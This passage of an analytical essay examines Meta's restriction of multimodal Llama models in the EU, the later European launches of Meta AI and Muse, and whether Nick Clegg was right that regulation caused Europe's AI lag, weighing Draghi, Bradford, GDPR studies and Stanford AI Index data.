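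### Legal caution or pressure on regulators?

Meta had good reason to be cautious. In May 2023 the DPC had fined it €1.2 billion, a record at the time, for sending Europeans' data to the United States. Axios reported that privacy regulators across Europe sent the company dozens of questions within weeks of the training pause. In July 2024 Meta also suspended its generative AI tools in Brazil, after the country's data protection authority ordered it to stop training on Brazilians' posts.

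The Decoder offered another explanation, arguing that Meta and Apple both believed withholding technology would push the EU to change its rules. Apple had announced in June 2024 that it would hold back its own AI features from the EU. The article inferred this motive from the two companies' conduct and cited no internal document or admission. Still, Meta did use the missing products in its lobbying. In September 2024, the month it published the Llama 3.2 licence, it coordinated the open letter asking for decisions that would let companies train on European data.

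The licence terms are better evidence than the July announcement that Meta withheld the models to apply pressure. They let American firms run the models on Europeans' photos, which made little sense if the worry was Europeans' privacy. The clause did little to protect the public, and it gave European developers a reason to complain to their own governments. This doesn't prove that Meta set out to apply pressure, since it may only have wanted to avoid contracts with EU customers while its dispute with the regulators continued. Most likely, Meta made the decision out of caution and then found it useful.

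ITPro quotes Margrethe Vestager, then a vice-president of the Commission, describing a similar refusal by Apple in June 2024 as a "stunning, open declaration" that it was disabling competition where it was already strong. But Apple had blamed the Digital Markets Act, which is about competition. Her remark came before Meta's announcement and didn't address privacy law, which was the subject of Meta's complaint.

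Meta, not Clegg, issued the July statement, though he was still its president of global affairs. When he said in Dublin that December that Europe would depend on "the generosity of strangers", Meta was already withholding its multimodal models from European developers.

### What has reached Europe since

Meta AI began to reach the EU on 20 March 2025, inside Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. ANSA's *Meta AI to be rolled out in Italy, EU* (2025) reported that it could chat in six European languages, and that Meta blamed the delay on a "complex legislative system". McKay reported in *Meta's AI Assistant Expands to 41 European Countries with Limited Capabilities* that the launch covered 41 European countries, but without all the features that Americans had. The Day After AI's *Meta AI Launches Across Europe with Text-Only Features for GDPR Compliance* quoted a Meta spokesperson as saying that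 the company was offering only a text model, and that it "wasn’t trained on first-party data from users in the EU".

This was close to the "second-rate experience" that Meta had refused to offer nine months earlier. Meta had decided that an assistant without European training data was worth launching after all. In April 2025 it also began letting EU owners of its Ray-Ban glasses ask the assistant about what they were looking at, which requires a model that can process images. That same month, Meta denied multimodal models to European developers under its Llama 4 policy.

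The restriction outlasted the dispute that caused it. Meta began training on Europeans' posts in May 2025, but in August 2026 its FAQ still listed the EU restriction for Llama 3.2, 3.3 and 4. Neglect is a more likely explanation than pressure on regulators, since Meta already had the training it wanted and had moved on to a new family of models called Muse.

Meta ended the exclusion for its newer open-weight models with Muse Glimmer, published on 10 August 2026. The model has 30 billion parameters, accepts text, images and video, and carries the Apache 2.0 licence (Hugging Face, *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer*, 2026). A Berlin start-up has the same rights to it as a company in California. In *Introducing Muse Glimmer* (2026), the developer Simon Willison welcomed the change from the "janky Llama licenses of old". Meta also promised an open-weight version of its larger Muse Spark 1.2, according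 to Constellation Research's *Meta releases open weight Muse Glimmer model*.

The Next Web's *Meta launches Muse Glimmer and presses Washington on open-weight AI* reports that Zuckerberg used the release to complain that American developers face restrictions on training data that their foreign rivals do not, which he said gives those rivals a head start in open-weight models. Two years earlier, Meta had made much the same complaint about Europe.

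Meta's personal agent, also called Muse, can do tasks such as answering email and making purchases through accounts the user connects. Meta introduced it in the United States on 8 September 2026, in Britain on 24 November and in the EU on 7 December, when it published *Meet Muse* (2026). EU users waited three months longer than Americans, but only 13 days longer than the British. Techkoll's *Metas AI-agent Muse har dykt upp i appbutiker i EU* (2026), a Swedish summary of press reports, says that one Swedish outlet linked the wait to EU rules. On 30 November, the Commission said that Meta had told it about the launch, and that the Commission had not so far designated Muse as a service subject to the Digital Markets Act's special obligations.

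According to GeekRadar's *Meta’s Muse arrives in the EU with separate controls* (2026), adults in the EU can use the agent on phones and on the web, and Meta plans to add it to its glasses in the coming months. Meta says it will not train on interactions that contain private messages or use Muse conversations for advertising. In the standard version, however, the setting that allows Meta to train on other conversations is on by default, so users who object have to switch it off.

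## Was Clegg right that regulation was making Europe fall behind?

Clegg was right that Europe is well behind the United States in AI, and that differences in rules between member states are part of the reason. But Europe's wider lag in technology began long before the EU regulated AI, and a shortage of capital probably explains more of it than digital law does. Since leaving Meta, Clegg has named a lack of capital as a cause.

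### Clegg's argument

Clegg made his fullest case in The Irish Times in June 2024. It runs as follows:

1. Europe is losing ground economically to the United States and China.
2. Generative AI could help to reverse this. Clegg cited a Goldman Sachs estimate that it could raise global GDP by 7% over ten years.
3. Complex EU rules, and laws that vary between member states, make companies hesitate to launch AI products in Europe.
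4. Europe should therefore complete its single market, avoid fragmented regulation and embrace open AI models.

Clegg cited the delayed AI assistants as evidence that regulation did harm, along with companies such as Volkswagen that were building AI products in the United States. The delays were real, but they can't explain a decline that he traced back thirty years and blamed mainly on the unfinished single market. He wrote that a digital start-up in Amsterdam has to deal with 27 different intellectual property laws, as well as varying licensing rules and data protection authorities, before it can operate across the EU.

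The Irish Times reported that when Clegg warned of a "museum continent" that December, he also asked what the point was of being "the first to regulate" if Europe was "the last to innovate".

### Do his figures hold up?

Clegg wrote that GDP per head in the EU was half that of the United States, at about $40,000 against $80,000. That is roughly right at market exchange rates, but many things cost less in Europe. Economists correct for this with purchasing power parity (PPP), which compares what incomes can buy.

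The Irish Times' *Nick Clegg’s attack on innovation in Europe is one-eyed*, a reply from July 2024, made this correction and put the gap at only 4% in 2022, citing the Brussels think tank Bruegel. But the 4% compares whole economies, and the EU had about 447 million people to America's 333 million. The EU's output per head, as a share of the American level, was therefore:

0.96 × 333 ÷ 447 ≈ 0.72

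That is about 28% less per person. Clegg's figure exaggerated the difference in living standards, and the reply's figure left most of it out.

Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, gave better numbers in his 2024 report for the European Commission, *The future of European competitiveness* (the Draghi report). He put the EU's GDP per head, adjusted for purchasing power, 34% below the American level in 2023. Lower productivity explained about 70% of the gap. Europeans working fewer hours explained the rest, partly because they take holidays they would not want to give up.

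Draghi put the same gap at 31% for 2002. On this measure, Europe was almost as far behind sixteen years before the GDPR came into force as it is today. Household incomes have diverged more. Since 2000, real disposable income per head has grown almost twice as much in the United States as in the EU.

Clegg's claims about companies were too strong. He wrote that none of Europe's 50 biggest companies was less than 30 years old, but according to the reply seven were, including Spotify and the Dutch payments company Adyen. He also wrote that none of the dozen most valuable unicorns (start-ups worth at least $1 billion) was European, but Revolut ranked eighth. Revolut is British, though, so its success is weak evidence of what the EU can produce. In *The False Choice Between Digital Regulation and Innovation* (2024), Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, found 14 European companies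 among the 100 most valuable unicorns in January 2024, six of them British.

His underlying point still holds after these corrections. According to Draghi's report, nobody had built an EU company worth more than €100 billion from scratch in the previous fifty years, while all six American companies worth over €1 trillion were founded in that period. Draghi's wording excludes two European companies. The German software company SAP was founded in 1972, two years too early to count, and ASML, the Dutch maker of chipmaking machines, began in 1984 as a joint venture involving Philips, so it wasn't built "from scratch". Even with both included, the contrast with the United States would be stark.

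Clegg gave no source for his claim that the EU had adopted 77 new pieces of digital legislation since 2019. Draghi counted about 100 tech-focused laws in total, so 77 is possible, depending on what counts as digital legislation. The number of laws is also a poor measure of the burden on companies, because when they face 27 different national laws, the EU usually replaces those with a single EU law. Clegg's call for the EU to finish the single market is therefore hard to reconcile with treating every new EU law as a step backwards.

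Much of the July reply was about aircraft, wind turbines, electric buses and high-speed trains. These are good examples of European success in engineering, but the complaint was about AI.

### How far behind is Europe in AI?

The figures below come from the latest comparison, the *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI. They are for 2025, and "Europe" includes Britain.

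| | United States | China | Europe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notable AI models released | 50 | 30 | 2 |
| Private investment in AI companies | $285.9bn | $12.4bn | $20.9bn |
| Growth in that investment since 2024 | 160% | 32% | 7% |
| Private investment in generative AI | $163.6bn | $1.5bn | $3.2bn |

The research organisation Epoch AI chooses the "notable" models by hand, looking for advances in the state of the art, historical significance or many citations. A different panel might have included a few more European models, but not enough to raise the count from two to fifty. One of the two was French and the other British, so the EU produced only one.

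American AI companies raised almost 14 times as much private money as European ones. One $40 billion OpenAI funding round was nearly twice Europe's total for the year.

Yet China released fifteen times as many notable models as Europe, even though European companies raised more money than Chinese ones. Stanford HAI warns that its figures leave out state funding, and estimates that Chinese AI companies received $184 billion of it between 2000 and 2023. The figures also leave out what large technology companies spend from their own profits. Alibaba, one of those companies, released 11 notable models in 2025. Europe has few such companies because it largely missed the internet boom that produced them.

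### Did regulation cause the lag?

Clegg's best support came from Draghi, three months after the article. According to ANSA's *AI opens window of opportunities for EU* (2024), Draghi criticized the GDPR and the AI Act most sharply. He complained about the more than 270 regulators active in digital networks, national authorities that add their own requirements to EU law, and limits on data that make it hard to assemble large training sets. heise online's *Draghi competition report* adds that he considered the ambitions of both laws praiseworthy but worried that their complexity and overlaps could undermine European industry's work on AI.

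But Draghi's complaint differs from Meta's in one important way. He argued in his report that only larger companies, often from outside the EU, can afford to comply with so many rules. If he is right, regulation costs Meta money but also protects it from smaller European competitors.

Draghi also described how a fragmented market leads to a shortage of capital. A start-up that can't easily expand across the EU has weaker prospects, so it needs less money and investors have less reason to supply it. The most ambitious founders look to America. Of the 147 unicorns that Europeans founded between 2008 and 2021, 40 moved their headquarters abroad, mostly to the United States. The EU raises 5% of the world's venture capital, compared with 52% for the United States. Draghi's other explanations have little to do with digital law. European companies pay two to three times as much for electricity as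 American ones, and only three EU research institutions rank among the world's top 50 by publications in leading journals.

#### Research on the GDPR

The GDPR is easier to study than the AI Act because it has been in force since 2018. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen, Kesler, Kummer and colleagues, 2022) examined 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store between 2016 and 2019, and found that the GDPR drove out about a third of available apps and that new apps fell by half in the quarters after it took effect. Jia, Jin and Wagman (2021) compared venture investment in the EU and the United States before and after the GDPR took effect, and found that investment in European technology start-ups fell relative to investment in American ones.

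*Designing Innovation-Friendly Regulation* (Meyers and de Streel, 2026) cites research by Blind, Niebel and Rammer suggesting that the GDPR also moved companies away from radical innovation and towards small improvements. Meyers and de Streel find this worrying because Draghi thought radical innovation was what Europe lacked most.

This is serious evidence for Clegg's view, but the studies cover apps, start-ups and companies in general, not developers of large AI models. Researchers also have difficulty separating the GDPR's effect on an app store from the effects of other changes Google made there. And some of the lost apps may have depended on collecting data that their users never wanted to share, in which case the law did what lawmakers intended.

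Meyers and de Streel conclude that the effect of regulation depends on its design. The EU's decision to require a single mobile phone standard, GSM, helped Nokia and Ericsson become world leaders in the 1990s. But the GDPR has not created the thriving European privacy technology industry that lawmakers hoped for.

#### Bradford's alternative explanation

Bradford accepts that Europe is far behind but denies that digital regulation is the main reason. Bradford points to four other causes:

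- The digital single market is fragmented, so companies struggle to grow across borders.
- Capital markets are underdeveloped, so growing companies can't raise enough money.
- Bankruptcy laws punish failure harshly, which discourages founders from taking risks.
- The EU does too little to attract skilled people from abroad.

DeepMind, the London AI company that Google bought in 2014, fits this explanation well. In remarks reported by the New Statesman, Clegg recognised that selling to an American company was its founders' quickest route to computing power and capital. The sale came four years before the GDPR came into force.

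Bradford's case has weak points. The EU already had a data protection law in 1995, so privacy rules could have held back European internet companies long before the GDPR. Fragmentation is also partly a regulatory problem, because 27 national authorities enforce one law in different ways. Clegg complained about exactly this, so he and Bradford disagree less than the title of her article suggests.

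Comparisons with other countries support Bradford's argument. Britain is outside the AI Act, yet its AI companies raised only $5.9 billion in 2025, or about $85 per inhabitant, compared with about $840 in the United States. Britain does have its own version of the GDPR, so privacy law might still explain the gap. Japan is a better test, because its copyright law is unusually permissive about AI training and it has nothing as demanding as the AI Act. Japanese AI companies raised $1.1 billion, about a quarter of what French ones did, so light regulation isn't enough to attract investment.

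Raluca Csernatoni, of the think tank Carnegie Europe, also argues in *The EU's AI Power Play* (2025) that fragmented markets, cautious investors and dependence on foreign cloud companies hold Europe back far more than regulation does. She overstates the role of state-backed investment in American dominance, since the $285.9 billion in Stanford's figures is private money. But she supports Clegg's case when she concedes that Europe's reputation for strict rules, deserved or not, puts off founders and investors before they begin. Companies that never started are hard to count, so this effect could be larger than the studies suggest.

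The AI Act is the least likely cause of Europe's lag because it was not yet in force when Clegg wrote his article, although some companies may have held back in anticipation of it. *Charting a European path to competitiveness* (2026), from CERRE, the Brussels think tank that also published Meyers and de Streel, notes that many of Draghi's recommendations had been on the EU's agenda for decades.

Clegg's diagnosis has moved closer to Bradford's. In an Observer article quoted by UnHerd (2025), he wrote that the single digital market "still does not exist in practice". Constantin reported that Clegg told the HumanX conference in September 2026 that Europe's problem was capital and a fragmented market, not talent. Capital and the fragmented market are two of Bradford's four causes, but she also thinks Europe is short of skilled people.

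### Should Europe leave the largest models to others?

Clegg has consistently advised Europe not to compete on foundation models. Hersey (2025), in *EU should focus on leapfrogging US in AI deployment*, reported from Davos that Clegg thought Europe was too far behind to do so and should instead try to overtake its rivals in using AI. At HumanX he again advised Europe to skip the race for large language models, this time recommending applications and "world models", which learn to predict how the physical world behaves.

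The cost of training supports him. Draghi expected training a single leading model could cost $10 billion by the end of the decade, about three times what all of Europe's generative AI companies raised in 2025. Countries can benefit from AI without leading its development. Stanford HAI ranks the United States only 24th in the share of people who use generative AI, at 28.3%. Europe has plenty of room to increase its use of AI, since Draghi found that 30% of large EU businesses but only 7% of small and medium-sized ones had adopted it in 2023.

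Europe risks depending on what Clegg called "the generosity of strangers", and Meta's ban on multimodal Llama had already shown the limits of that generosity. Europe has already become dependent in this way in cloud computing. According to Csernatoni, Amazon, Google and Microsoft hold nearly 70% of the European market, while the largest European provider holds 2%.

If Europe specialises in applications, as Clegg proposed, its companies have less to fear from the AI Act's duties for large models than from the Act's postponed rules on high-risk uses, such as software for hiring or medical care.

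Clegg sounds less relaxed about dependence on American technology now that he has left Meta. At a 2026 event for Efekta, an education company he advises, he urged European companies not to let AI be "driven, once again, by American players", according to The PIE News' *Nick Clegg urges Europe to get its act together on AI*.

### Does it matter that Clegg worked for Meta?

Critics said at once that Clegg was arguing for his employer. The July reply attributed his article to Meta's frustration with EU rules. Walsh thought Clegg wanted the EU to "back off" and let American companies exploit Europeans' data, and noted that he was promoting a Paris programme for start-ups building on Meta's models. Both of Clegg's main recommendations did suit Meta. Simpler rules would have helped it train on European posts, and enthusiasm for open models would have brought more users to Llama.

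Meyers and de Streel, whose project had support or input from Amazon and Microsoft, advise particular scepticism when large, established companies push for deregulation and smaller, younger ones oppose it. By that test, Clegg's case is mixed. Several big European companies backed Meta's open letter of September 2024, so the complaint did not come only from American firms. But an alliance of smaller digital firms called for something close to the opposite of building on Meta's Llama. Csernatoni reports that in March 2025 nearly a hundred European industry leaders supported the alliance's call for investment in European infrastructure and less reliance on foreign technology.

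Clegg's interest in the matter does not make him wrong. Draghi, who was not promoting Llama models, also blamed fragmented rules. Walsh, though scornful, agreed that Europe was behind but blamed a lack of investment. Clegg's interest is more apparent in what he left out. His 2024 article recommended open models like Meta's and did not mention a shortage of venture capital. He began to stress capital after joining Hiro Capital, which was seeking more than €500 million for a fund to invest in growing European companies. Capacity's *AI titan Yann LeCun and ex-deputy PM Nick Clegg, team up* (2025) reports that Yann LeCun, a prominent advocate of world models, joined the firm's new venture with him. Clegg's current diagnosis suits his new job, though it also fits the evidence better than his earlier one.

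Meta has continued to make the case without Clegg. At an event the company held in Brussels on 24 March 2026, Reinisch described AI as increasingly a contest between the United States and China (*Can Europe Seize the AI Moment?*). He said that Europe faced a "relevance crisis" more than a crisis of sovereignty, and would miss its chance if it waited until it could build every layer of the technology itself. This advice serves Meta's interests, since the company sells some of those layers, though Clegg had given much the same advice at Davos.

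Reinisch called for "fewer self-inflicted barriers" and found the EU's efforts to simplify its laws underwhelming. His one specific example was a requirement for replaceable batteries, which he said did not suit Meta's AI glasses. Such a rule would be just as awkward for glasses without AI. He did not name the GDPR or the AI Act.
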